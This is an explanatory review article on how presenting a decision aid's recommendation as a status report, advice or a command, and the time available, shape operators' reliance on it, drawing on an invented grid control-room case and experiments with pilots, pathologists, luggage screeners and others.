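# How presenting an AI recommendation as advice or as an order changes what operators do under time pressure

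## When does a recommendation work as an order?

Decision aids are instruments and programs that monitor a process and show the people running it what is happening or what to do. Pilots, clinicians, emergency dispatchers, drivers and weapons crews all use them. Some are AI systems trained on data, while many older ones follow fixed rules that engineers wrote. Most formally leave the final decision to an operator, the person who must decide or act while the task is running. Whether the operator can refuse a recommendation in practice depends on how the aid presents it and how much time is left.

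Consider an electricity control room (the case is invented). Line 14, a high-voltage transmission line, is carrying a little more current than its engineers rated it for. It can bear that for a while, but not indefinitely. Opening breaker 7, a remotely operated switch, would push some of the current onto neighbouring lines. One and the same aid, working from the same measurements, could put any of these in front of the operator:

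- (a) "Line 14 at 104% of rating."
- (b) Three possible actions, one of which is to open breaker 7.
- (c) "Recommended: open breaker 7."
- (d) The same action, already selected, so that one key press carries it out. Declining it takes a supervisor's code.
- (e) "Breaker 7 opens in 20 seconds unless cancelled."

The operator has full authority to keep breaker 7 closed in every version. Suppose that opening it would be a mistake, because a maintenance crew took a neighbouring line out of service this morning and the aid's records are out of date. With (a), the operator would make this mistake only after thinking of breaker 7 unprompted. With (b), the operator would have to choose it over two other options. With (c), it is the only option on the screen, and the operator needs a reason to reject it. With (d), the operator needs a reason and also has to reach a supervisor by phone. With (e), the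 operator has to doubt the recommendation, check it and press cancel within 20 seconds, and an operator who is busy with another alarm accepts it without knowing.

So operators have less practical freedom further down the list, though (d) and (e) restrict different operators. An operator who is already certain that the aid is wrong would prefer (e), where refusing takes one button press, while one who only suspects it would prefer (d), where breaker 7 stays closed while they check.

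GridOptions is one of the first AI decision aids used in a real grid control room. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), it offers only one mode, AI assistance with full human control, though the paper also raises the possibility of more advanced modes.

### What a designer can change

The five screens differ in several ways at once, and it helps to pull the differences apart.

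One factor is what the message contains. A status display, such as (a), shows what is happening and leaves the choice of action to the operator. A command display, such as (c), shows which action to take. The menu in (b) is somewhere between the two.

Another factor is how forcefully the recommendation is presented, which depends on its wording, colour, sound, size and position on the screen, and on whether one option is already highlighted. The grid example barely specifies these details. Few people would expect operators to treat "Recommended: open breaker 7" in small grey type the same way as "OPEN BREAKER 7" in flashing red with a horn, even though the content is the same.

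The effort needed to decline a recommendation also varies, and can be zero. A required override is an extra step that the operator must complete to decline, such as a typed reason, a second person's approval, or the supervisor's code in (d). A hard stop blocks the operator's own chosen action, either entirely or until someone outside approves it.

The last factor is what happens if the operator doesn't respond in time. In a consent design, the system acts only after the operator approves, while in a veto design it acts unless the operator stops it within a set time. No response therefore counts as refusal in the first and approval in the second. Consent designs can have time limits too. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) describes a document-sorting tool that proposes merging or splitting groups of documents, gives the user some time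 to accept or decline, and makes the change if the user clicks accept. A user who responds too slowly loses only the suggestion.

An advisory presentation leaves the operator a practical chance to weigh a recommendation and decline it. A directive presentation makes following the recommendation the expected, easiest or automatic course, whatever it is called. Pilots, for example, must obey one aircraft collision alert that is officially named an "advisory". Regulators also have their own legal definitions. By the definitions used here, screen (b) is advisory, while (d) and (e) are directive. Screen (c) could be either, depending on workplace practices that a screenshot would not show. For example, it works as an order in a control room where the shift manager asks about every departure from the aid's recommendations.

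Time pressure means having less time than the operator would need to judge the case unaided or to check the advice. Twenty seconds is enough if the operator only has to glance at an outage list on the next monitor, but not if they have to phone a substation. In *Automation as alien*, Thomas Sheridan (2014) asked whether air traffic controllers who step in only when automation alerts them would have time to drop an unrelated task, observe and understand the situation, make a decision, and communicate it to the aircraft. A designer who times only the press of the cancel button measures only the last of these steps.

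### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. In the grid case, that other information is the outage list. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, credits the concept to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses nearly the same definition and adds that researchers first studied the bias in older automation and have since found it with AI tools, including those for medical diagnostics.

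*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about language models that audit software, gives the standard terms for two kinds of error. People commit errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. For example, an operator commits the first kind by following advice to open breaker 7 that was based on stale records, and the second by overlooking an overload on line 9 because no alert came up. How a recommendation is presented most directly affects errors of commission, because errors of omission involve no recommendation.

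The size of automation bias depends partly on the interface as well as on the operator. *Trusting the Tool* cites a systematic review of clinical decision support that identified two factors through which the bias operates: how the aid presents its advice and how much effort it takes to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the bias's size and persistence appear to vary with task, interface and accountability. The EU's AI Act, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines, focuses more on the operator, requiring that human overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency.

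Operators can also show the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, which is reluctance to use an automated aid even when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US Military Academy participants with the general public, treats both algorithm aversion and automation bias as core challenges for military AI. For operators who ignore good warnings, a more forceful screen may be the better design.

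### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers already have a vocabulary for some of this. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, their work on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they did so because people at the time tended to think a system was either automated or not.

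At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts automatically. From level 7 up, the computer acts without asking. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, informs the human only on request at level 8, and decides whether to inform the human at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

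In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second way to classify automation, by the kind of work the machine takes over. Their four stages are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. In the control room these would be reading the current on line 14, comparing it with the line's rating, choosing to open breaker 7, and opening it.

| Screen | Level (1978) | Furthest stage the aid takes on (2000) | What declining takes | If the operator does nothing |
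|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Status | 1 | Analysis | Nothing to decline | Line 14 stays overloaded |
| (b) Three actions | 3 | Choice, in part | Picking something else | Line 14 stays overloaded |
| (c) One recommendation | 4 | Choice | Disregarding it | Line 14 stays overloaded |
| (d) Preselected, code to decline | 5 | Execution, after approval | A supervisor's code | Line 14 stays overloaded |
| (e) Countdown | 6 | Execution | One press within 20 seconds | Breaker 7 opens |

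The stages fix one obvious defect of the levels. Screen (a) is at level 1, which means no assistance, even though the aid has measured the current and calculated the percentage. Separating analysis from choice accounts for that work and also distinguishes a status display from a command display.

Neither scheme fully covers the last two columns, and neither covers force. If (d) didn't require the supervisor's code, declining would take one key press, but the screen would still be at level 5. If (c) were reworded as a bare "Open breaker 7", it would still be at level 4. A veto window counts as level 6 whether it lasts two seconds or two hours. An engineer could therefore truthfully report that a level 5 system keeps the human in charge, even if almost nobody on a night shift would decline its recommendations.

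It would be unfair to blame Sheridan for this. In his book, he acknowledges the criticism that the scale gives designers no guidance and replies that the original paper was never intended to give any. Canellas and Haga (2020), writing about automated cars, quote his later statement that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". Others object to using a single scale. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that it wrongly treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control, and proposes measuring the two on separate axes. The grid case partly supports him, because giving (e) a longer countdown and a larger cancel button increases human control without changing the level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning raise the more practical objection that predictions from such models often fail to match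 what operators do in complex working environments.

The ten levels are a poor measure of how free an operator is to say no, but they remain useful as names, and researchers still use them that way. The scoping review of visual analytics sorted its systems by level and found only five of the ten in use.

### Counting right and wrong advice separately

A better measure would start from behaviour and use two rates. The following rate when right is the share of correct recommendations that operators follow, and the following rate when wrong is the share of incorrect recommendations that they follow. The overall rate at which operators follow recommendations is nearly useless on its own.

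For example, suppose two screen designs each show 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and that declining a wrong recommendation always leads to the correct action.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Overall following rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong final decisions | 8 | 32 |

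Operators follow recommendations at the same overall rate under both designs, but design B produces four times as many wrong decisions. Operators using B follow four recommendations in five whether the advice is good or bad, so their refusals are no better than chance. They would make fewer errors, only 20, if they obeyed every time.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications and was right 75% of the time. The researchers independently varied whether participants saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications alongside the combined one, and whether they saw written explanations. Showing the separate verdicts made participants more likely to follow the combined advice, whether it was right or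 wrong, and adding explanations increased this further. Participants took agreement between the two separate verdicts as a reason to follow the advice, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. The experiment did not vary how much time participants had.

It is less clear whether the separate verdicts helped. Mishra and colleagues also measured how well people followed right advice and overrode wrong advice, taken together, and the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. The separate verdicts made people follow advice more often but did not clearly make them better at telling right advice from wrong. Measuring only how often people followed advice would not have shown this.

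*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Of the 22 studies of AI-assisted decisions it reviewed, 20 used a step-by-step procedure in which people typically decide alone, see the advice and decide again. Researchers can then count how often people keep or abandon a correct first answer after wrong advice, and how often they keep or change a wrong one after correct advice, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lays out. *Stuck on Suggestions* measures automation bias using only the cases where people abandon a correct first judgement for the AI's mistake.

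An operator in front of screen (e) never records a first judgement. The overload and the countdown arrive together. In such settings the two following rates are often all that anyone can collect, and they lump together operators whom the aid persuaded and operators who would have opened breaker 7 anyway. (Of the 22 studies, 20 also used novices, which is a further step away from a control room.)

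A high following rate does not prove undue influence, because the advice may be good. If an aid is right 98 times in 100 and its operators follow it 98 times, they may have rejected both mistakes, or they may have followed both and rejected two correct recommendations. With only two errors, an observer learns little about how often operators follow the aid when it is wrong.

Experimenters plant extra errors in an aid's recommendations so that they have enough cases to measure how often operators follow a wrong one. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid of constantly high accuracy than with one whose accuracy varied. Experiments with many planted errors may therefore understate how readily operators follow a wrong recommendation from an aid that is rarely wrong.

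The clearest evidence comes from changing one feature of the screen while keeping the recommendations the same. For example, comparable operators could work through the same cases, some with (d) and others with a version of (d) that anyone can decline with one key. If the operators using (d) open breaker 7 in error more often, then requiring the supervisor's code caused the extra errors, however good or bad the advice was.

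## What does time pressure do to people who receive automated advice?

A deadline can change how often people follow a recommendation even when nothing on the screen changes. Researchers often assume that time pressure increases reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how heavily programmers rely on AI tools, gave some participants one hour to build a web application and others four, and tested the measure by checking whether it was higher in the one-hour group. The paper calls the evidence for this effect of time pressure "robust".

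Some experiments found that people relied more on automated advice under a deadline, one found no change, and one found less reliance. The researchers shortened different parts of the decision, which explains much of the conflict.

### When following is the better bet

We assume that the aid in the invented control room is right about breaker 7 in 85 cases out of 100. Without help, an operator would be right in 90 cases with a full minute to read the outage list and look at the neighbouring lines, but in only 70 with ten seconds. To keep the arithmetic simple, we also assume that opening and not opening are equally likely to be correct, and that the operator and the aid make mistakes independently.

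| | One minute | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone is right | 90% | 70% |
| Aid alone is right | 85% | 85% |
| When they disagree, the operator is right | 61% | 29% |
| Better policy when they disagree | Keep own answer | Follow the aid |
| Wrong recommendations followed under that policy | 10% | 100% |

When the time limit drops from one minute to ten seconds, the operator's own judgement becomes worse than the aid's, although the aid is no better and the operator is no more gullible. Deferring to the aid then gives 85 right decisions instead of 70, but it also means following every wrong recommendation. A sharp rise in how often operators follow wrong recommendations is therefore not enough to show that haste made them careless.

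Real operators are more certain about some cases than others. Some of the aid's errors are obvious even with ten seconds left, and a sensible operator would override the aid then and defer otherwise.

Checking advice also takes time, and even a check that fits within the deadline uses seconds that an operator may need for another alarm. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a working AI assistant with 13 family doctors. The assistant listened to their consultations with simulated patients and displayed possible diagnoses. The researchers set no deadline, and consultations with the assistant ran 10.7% longer on average. The assistant also prompted doctors to ask more questions, so they did not spend all of the extra time weighing its diagnoses. But a doctor with a fixed appointment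 slot would have had to take that time from something else.

All this assumes that people know roughly how good the aid is, and often they don't. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people underestimated imperfect aids, apparently because they expected a machine to be flawless and judged it harshly for each error. The review also cites an estimate that an aid right less than about 70 to 75% of the time can leave people worse off than no aid at all. Deferring to an aid like that is a poor choice even when time is short.

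### Missing an error that was there to see

Reasonable deference to automated advice is different from failing to notice an error. An operator who opens breaker 7 based on stale records, without glancing at the outage list, has missed an error they had time to catch.

Time pressure also makes this kind of failure more likely. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) describes how people under time pressure focus on whatever stands out, combine less of the available information, and may require less evidence before deciding. On most screens a recommendation stands out more than an outage list, so people in a hurry probably focus on the recommendation.

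Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants with 12 seconds used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Showing more of how the aid worked improved accuracy overall but did not remove the harm from the shorter deadline, perhaps because people need time to read an explanation.

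A formula from Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, helps to separate deference from bias. In words, for a yes-or-no decision:

odds of choosing "yes" = (odds from what the person sees)^α × (odds from the AI's answer)^β × (odds before seeing either)^γ

An unbiased person has all three exponents equal to 1 and weights each source correctly. Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an answer already given, corresponds to a β above 1, which means the person gives the AI's answer too much weight.

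A short look pushes the first term towards even odds, because the person has seen less. The AI's answer then has more influence on the result, even if β stays at 1. Agreement with the AI can therefore rise under time pressure without any bias, and researchers who record only agreement cannot tell whether bias or having seen less caused the rise. Cases where the person demonstrably knew better help to distinguish the two.

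### Faces that disappear after two seconds

Experimenters create time pressure in several ways. They can limit viewing time by removing the case after a few seconds, then let people take as long as they want to answer. They can limit response time by making people examine the case, weigh it and answer before a countdown ends. Or they can increase workload by adding cases or a second task, which leaves people less attention for each decision even though no single decision is timed. Control room operators can face all three at once, but most experiments use only one.

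In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) created time pressure by shortening viewing time. They recruited 129 people in the US online and showed each person 78 pairs of unfamiliar faces in three blocks of 26. Each pair stayed on screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, depending on the block. After the pair disappeared, participants judged whether the photographs showed one person or two and rated their confidence. They then saw a simulated face recognition system's answer and made a final decision, without seeing the faces again and with no time limit.

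The researchers built the aid from a real recognition system that had matched every pair correctly. They reversed its answers on six of the pairs it had found closest, which made the aid 92.3% accurate, and told participants that figure.

The aid raised accuracy from 65.3% for first answers to 78.9% for final ones, and the gain was significantly larger at 2 seconds than at 10. Participants also changed their answers more often after the shortest viewing time (17.7% of pairs) than after 10 seconds (14.8%).

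People who saw the faces for only 2 seconds may have switched answers more often mostly because they made more mistakes to begin with, so an accurate aid contradicted them more often. Hua and colleagues raise this explanation themselves. The averages in the paper imply that about 37% of first answers were wrong at 2 seconds and 32% at 10. Dividing the switching rates by those figures gives 0.48 switches per wrong first answer after a short look and 0.46 after a long one, so time pressure seems to have made people only slightly more willing, if at all, to switch when the aid contradicted them.

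Participants' confidence affected how often they switched to the aid's answer much more than time pressure did. When the aid was wrong, participants who had guessed switched to its answer on 33% of trials, while those who had said they were definitely sure switched on 6.7%. The pattern was almost the same when the aid was right. These percentages include trials where the participant already agreed with the aid, so they are lower than the switching rates for disagreements alone. As the better-bet account predicts, people deferred more often when they had little evidence of their own.

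Participants did not follow the aid often enough to get its full benefit. Following it every time would have given 92.3% accuracy, but they reached only 77.6% with 2 seconds and 79.8% with 10. They rejected many of its correct verdicts and accepted some of its wrong ones.

The researchers expected participants to accept more of the aid's errors when they had less time to look, but found no significant increase. On trials where the aid was wrong, final answers were less accurate than first answers in every condition, by 44% in relative terms at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 and 31% at 10. The larger drops at the two shorter times fit the prediction, but each participant saw only two wrong verdicts per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Citing it as evidence that haste leaves people's ability to catch errors intact would be a mistake.

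An earlier version of the experiment with an easier set of faces showed a similar pattern but no significant effects, apparently because participants did so well unaided that the aid could add little. The faces had gone by the time the verdict appeared, so participants could not go back and check. This limits what the experiment can show about operators, because it measures how people treat advice after a poor look at the evidence, not how they treat it when the evidence is on screen and they have no time to consult it.

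### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

In the pathology experiment from *Stuck on Suggestions*, 25 pathologists, two trainees and one laboratory specialist estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they did it again with estimates from a working AI system on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown shortened the response time for half of the images.

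The researchers measured how far each person moved from their unaided estimate towards the AI's. A pathologist who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and then answered 30% had moved halfway, which scores 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a modest but statistically significant difference.

This score has a flaw. It ignores direction, so a pathologist who went from 20% down to 10%, away from the AI, would still score 0.25. Hurried estimates are presumably less consistent, and some of the increase could be noise of that kind. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that does take direction into account. In that model the weight on the AI's estimate went from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, while the weight on the person's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The agreement between the two methods makes the finding more believable.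 (*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports nearly identical scores, 0.49 and 0.55, but apparently from the same experiment, so it does not count as a second confirmation.)

People gave the AI more weight under time pressure, but wrong advice did not overturn more of their correct judgements. For this part of the analysis, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the proportion of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. Wrong advice turned a correct judgement into an incorrect one in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, the final estimates missed the truth by 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 otherwise. The errors may therefore have been larger under time pressure, but with 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread, the difference could be due to chance.

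The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Yet across both conditions it corrected only 29 wrong judgements about the 25% line and made 38 right ones wrong. Despite the lower average error, the aid might not suit a laboratory that uses the estimates to decide which samples to sequence.

### Luggage screening, where the aid was no better than the people

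In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) also limited response time but found no sign that the limit increased dependence on the aid. Their 45 participants, all novices, had either 5 or 10 seconds per bag to look for guns and knives in X-ray images. They could see only a small patch of the image at a time and moved the patch with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each bag they searched.

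For half of the bags, a simulated aid displayed a green or red signal before the image appeared. It was right 85% of the time, and nearly all of its mistakes were false alarms. Participants were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). The shorter deadline lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, and this drop did not differ significantly between aided and unaided work.

This fits the betting account rather well, because even the hurried participants were about as accurate as the aid and so had little to gain by deferring to it. Rieger and colleagues make the same point, and add that earlier experiments that did find more reliance under pressure had used much tighter deadlines.

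The search records show that when a bag contained no weapon, participants with the aid stopped sooner and uncovered less of the image than they did working alone, under both deadlines. The aid was not good enough to justify checking less.

Rieger and Manzey published another luggage-screening experiment in 2022, which later papers cite for findings that seem to conflict. *Stuck on Suggestions* lists it as a case of reduced reliance under time pressure. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites it because Rieger and Manzey's participants, who had 4.5 or 9 seconds, agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Both findings can be true, because people can follow an aid less often overall and still accept a large share of its errors.

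### Whichever answer came first

In the student-performance experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, 47 online participants predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. After 15 practice cases with feedback, they judged 36 new cases, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. They saw a simple machine-learning model's prediction on screen before giving their own. The researchers reversed the prediction in eight cases that the model had got right, choosing cases where a trained participant had a fair chance of spotting the error.

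Participants rejected 48% of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the model only about a tenth of the time, however long they had. Extra time therefore made people disagree more where they had reason to, but not in general.

The researchers interpret this as anchoring, in which people start from the machine's answer and take time to adjust away from it. The estimated effect is imprecise, with each extra second increasing disagreement by between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points. The researchers also told participants that the model was 85% accurate, when only 58.3% of the predictions in the test were correct. Someone who believed the 85% figure and had ten seconds to think had a decent reason to defer. The experiment shows that time pressure prevents people from making some corrections they could otherwise have made,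 but not how much of this effect comes from bias.

In a second experiment, the same team gave participants 25 seconds for cases where the model's confidence was low and 10 seconds where it was high. Overall accuracy was roughly the same as under other ways of dividing the time, but participants who also saw the model's confidence became better at rejecting its errors when that confidence was low.

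*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) seems to contradict this. Participants solved spatial puzzles and estimated counts, answering once before the AI's suggestion appeared and again afterwards. The researchers separately varied the time allowed for the first answer and the time allowed to weigh the suggestion. People with more time to weigh the suggestion were more likely to follow it, though in general participants tended to keep their first answers.

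The two results are compatible if time pressure makes people keep whichever answer came first. People need time to find reasons to reject that answer, whether it came from the machine or was their own. The trauma clinicians discussed in the next section, who decided before a recommendation appeared, may be an example of people keeping their own answer.

| Study | Which answer came first | What the researchers cut short | What people did with less time |
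|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | The machine's | Response time | Followed planted errors more |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | The machine's, beside the image | Response time | Gave the AI more weight |
| Rieger and colleagues | The machine's | Response time | No detectable change in reliance |
| Cao and colleagues | Their own | Time to weigh the suggestion | Followed it less |
| Hua and colleagues | Their own | Viewing time | Changed their answers more |

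(The pathologists had also made their own estimates, but two weeks earlier, so the machine's number was the fresh one.)

The face-matching result looks like an exception, since people answered first and still switched more under pressure. But only their time to view the faces was limited, so they had a weak first answer and as long as they wanted to change it. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, by contrast, the effect of a shorter first look depended on the task. Less time can push people towards the aid or away from it, depending on whether it impairs their own judgement or limits their chance to revise it.

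This interpretation draws on experiments with different tasks and aids, and not all the evidence fits it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), overreliance on advice that appeared after a first answer rose marginally under time pressure, though the researchers did not test the two phases separately. Still, the interpretation gives designers a reason to treat the order of advice and first judgement as a separate design choice. By this reasoning, the order on screen (e) in the control room is a poor one, because the machine's answer comes first and the countdown leaves little time to adjust away from it.

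### Professionals under pressure

Students and online volunteers have less knowledge and practice to rely on than experienced operators. In the pathology experiment, the weight a person gave the AI was 0.06 lower for each step up in experience (for example, from under five years to five to ten). The countdown raised that weight by about the same amount. The comparison is rough, since people with long careers may differ in other ways, but it suggests that the ten-second countdown did not make veterans rely on the AI as much as novices did.

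The military evidence on reliance is limited. Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, who played drone operators deciding whether to attack, with 4 or 15 seconds per decision. In some blocks, an AI recommendation appeared after they had reviewed the scenario. The researchers report no effect of the deadline on how often participants attacked. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions under the 4-second limit (70.8 against 73.3, on a scale from −100 to 100), and the presence of AI advice lowered the rating more, from 75.2 to 69.1. The researchers interpret the drop under the shorter limit as support for the idea that haste leads to overreliance. But people can feel less responsible for a decision without having deferred to the advice, and the researchers don't report how often participants followed correct or incorrect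 recommendations.

Professionals also make errors without time pressure that could easily be blamed on it. In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, family doctors had no deadline, yet when the assistant was wrong, they put its diagnosis first in an estimated 55.8% of cases. Doctors who could not see the assistant's suggestions arrived at the same wrong diagnosis in 38.8% of cases. The difference was not statistically significant, and the cases were deliberately hard. Without that comparison group, researchers would have counted every shared mistake as deference to the AI.

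None of the experiments with professionals recreates the workload of a bad shift. The pathology researchers acknowledge that pressure in their field usually comes from a backlog of cases rather than a countdown. In *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), 25 US emergency medical clinicians described work in which radio traffic, bystanders and a deteriorating patient compete for their attention, and said they fall back on their training under stress. The paper also cites a simulated cardiac emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication and their recall of the case got worse. A crew in that state might carry out a familiar instruction correctly but forget a detail that made it wrong for the patient.

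## Do people decide differently when told what to do instead of what is happening?

In several experiments, people decided differently when told what to do instead of what was happening, and the difference matters most when the aid is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from pilots who dealt with ice in a flight simulator.

Ice can stall an aircraft's main wing or its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. A stalled surface stops producing the lift it should. To recover from a wing stall, pilots lower the nose and add power. To recover from a tailplane stall, they do nearly the opposite, pulling the nose up and retracting the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one stall for the other makes it worse.

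Sarter and Schroeder (2001) divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. Each pilot flew 20 simulated landing approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that showed how to respond. The simulated aid gave correct information 70% of the time. The experiment had no countdown, but a pilot has little time to respond when an aircraft is close to stalling on approach.

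*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, including Sarter, 2002) reports that pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. Pilots with an aid stalled 18% of the time when its information was accurate and 89% of the time when it was not. These figures combine the command and status displays. Each display was better than no aid when it was right and worse than no aid when it was wrong, but a wrong command did more harm than a wrong status report. Wrong information also did more harm when the pilots were unfamiliar with the kind of icing they had met.

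If those rates held for every icing approach, pilots using an aid that was right 70% of the time would stall on about 39% of approaches, which is more often than with no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to do as well with it as without it. Reviewers of this research have estimated that threshold at 70 to 75% for aids in general. It was higher here because inaccurate information raised the stall rate by 59 percentage points, while accurate information lowered it by only 12.

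The pilots had few ways to catch a wrong diagnosis. Bragg and colleagues also surveyed regional airline pilots, and 93% of the 386 who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. Pilots cannot see the tailplane from their seats, and at night they may not see much of the wing either. The simulator did give them one independent clue by reproducing the shaking of the airframe or the controls that comes with real icing. A pilot could have noticed that the shaking did not fit the display.

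### Why a wrong command is harder to catch

Suppose there is ice on the tailplane, but the aid misdiagnoses it as wing icing. A pilot with the status display sees the wing-icing diagnosis and feels shaking that suggests tailplane icing. Both are about where the ice is, so the conflict is fairly easy to notice. A pilot with the command display sees only a recovery manoeuvre. To notice the same conflict, this pilot has to work out which diagnosis the manoeuvre assumes and compare it with the shaking.

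That extra step comes when the pilot has the least time for it, and it is easy to skip. Bragg and colleagues write that command displays are attractive because they save the crew from having to work out an action from a diagnosis. A crew that doesn't have to do this has less reason to think about the diagnosis at all.

Similarly, an operator in the invented control room who sees only that line 14 is overloaded would have to work out where the current could go, and so would have a reason to look at the outage list. If the screen instead showed "Recommended: open breaker 7", the operator could act without looking at the list.

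The control room also shows an advantage of status displays that the icing experiment could not measure. The stale outage records make it wrong to open breaker 7, but line 14 really is at 104%. An aid that chooses an action can go wrong in choosing as well as in measuring, and a status display avoids the mistakes of the choosing stage. Sarter and Schroeder held the accuracy of the information at 70% overall. In real use, a command display would probably be wrong more often than a status display that relied on the same sensors. (Operators choose badly too, of course, and a good command display protects them from that.)

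This explanation fits the results, but Sarter and Schroeder did not test it directly. Pilots with the command display may have acted sooner and so had less time to notice anything odd. Pilots with the status display also did worse than pilots with no aid when the display was wrong, even though it showed them the mistaken diagnosis. A status such as "ice on the wing" is still a machine's conclusion, and a pilot can accept it as uncritically as an order. Pilots who could see the aid's measurements as well as its diagnosis might have done better than either group.

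With only nine pilots in each group, the size of the gap between the two displays is also uncertain.

### Putting the evidence next to the command

A designer can also show both what is happening and what to do. Pilots have used such a combination for decades in the flight director, an instrument that calculates how to steer and displays the answer as a cross for the pilot to follow. It uses fixed rules, not AI.

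Engineers developed the flight director because pilots needed time to combine the readings of several instruments, and large aircraft then took more time to respond. Small deviations grew before pilots could correct them. The flight director detects a deviation almost at once, and the pilot only has to follow a cross on the display. Most aircraft also display the raw data, which show how far the aircraft is from the two radio beams that mark the correct path to the runway. But the original landing display of the B-1B, an American bomber, was a pure command display, with the cross and no raw data. A later redesign added the raw data.

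In *An Evaluation of B-1B Pilot Performance During Simulated Instrument Approaches*, Purvis (1992) had twelve B-1 pilots each fly eight approaches with the cross alone and eight with the raw data added, in a simulator with no outside view. Purvis expected the raw data to make their flying more accurate. Instead, the average sideways error rose from 0.020 to 0.028 degrees, while the average vertical error fell from 0.070 to 0.060 degrees. Both differences were statistically significant but had no practical importance, because they came to less than two feet at the height where a pilot decides whether to land, and the bomber's runways are 300 feet wide. The pilots reported about the same workload with either display.

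The twelve pilots still wanted the raw data. Nine would have flown by the cross alone down to 200 feet as long as everything else looked normal, but none would have gone lower without some indication of the aircraft's position. On a scale of one to five, they rated the command-only display 4.75 for ease of use on the last part of the approach and 2.75 for helping them keep track of their situation.

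Purvis called this a paradox, since the pilots were asking for information that did not improve their flying. But every steering command in the experiment was correct. The Air Force teaches its pilots to compare the raw data with the cross and treats a disagreement as sufficient reason to abandon a landing, and in these sixteen approaches the two had no reason to disagree. Purvis found that showing the raw data had very little downside, but did not test how much it helps pilots when the command is wrong.

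Purvis excluded one pilot from the analysis because their results with the combined display were more than five standard deviations away from everyone else's, although they flew normally with the cross alone. Purvis concluded that the pilot had disregarded the instructions. Perhaps the pilot ignored the cross and steered by the raw data, which would mean that adding evidence to a command display occasionally leads an operator to ignore the command and work more slowly from the evidence. One pilot is weak evidence, but the exclusion makes the combined display look safer.

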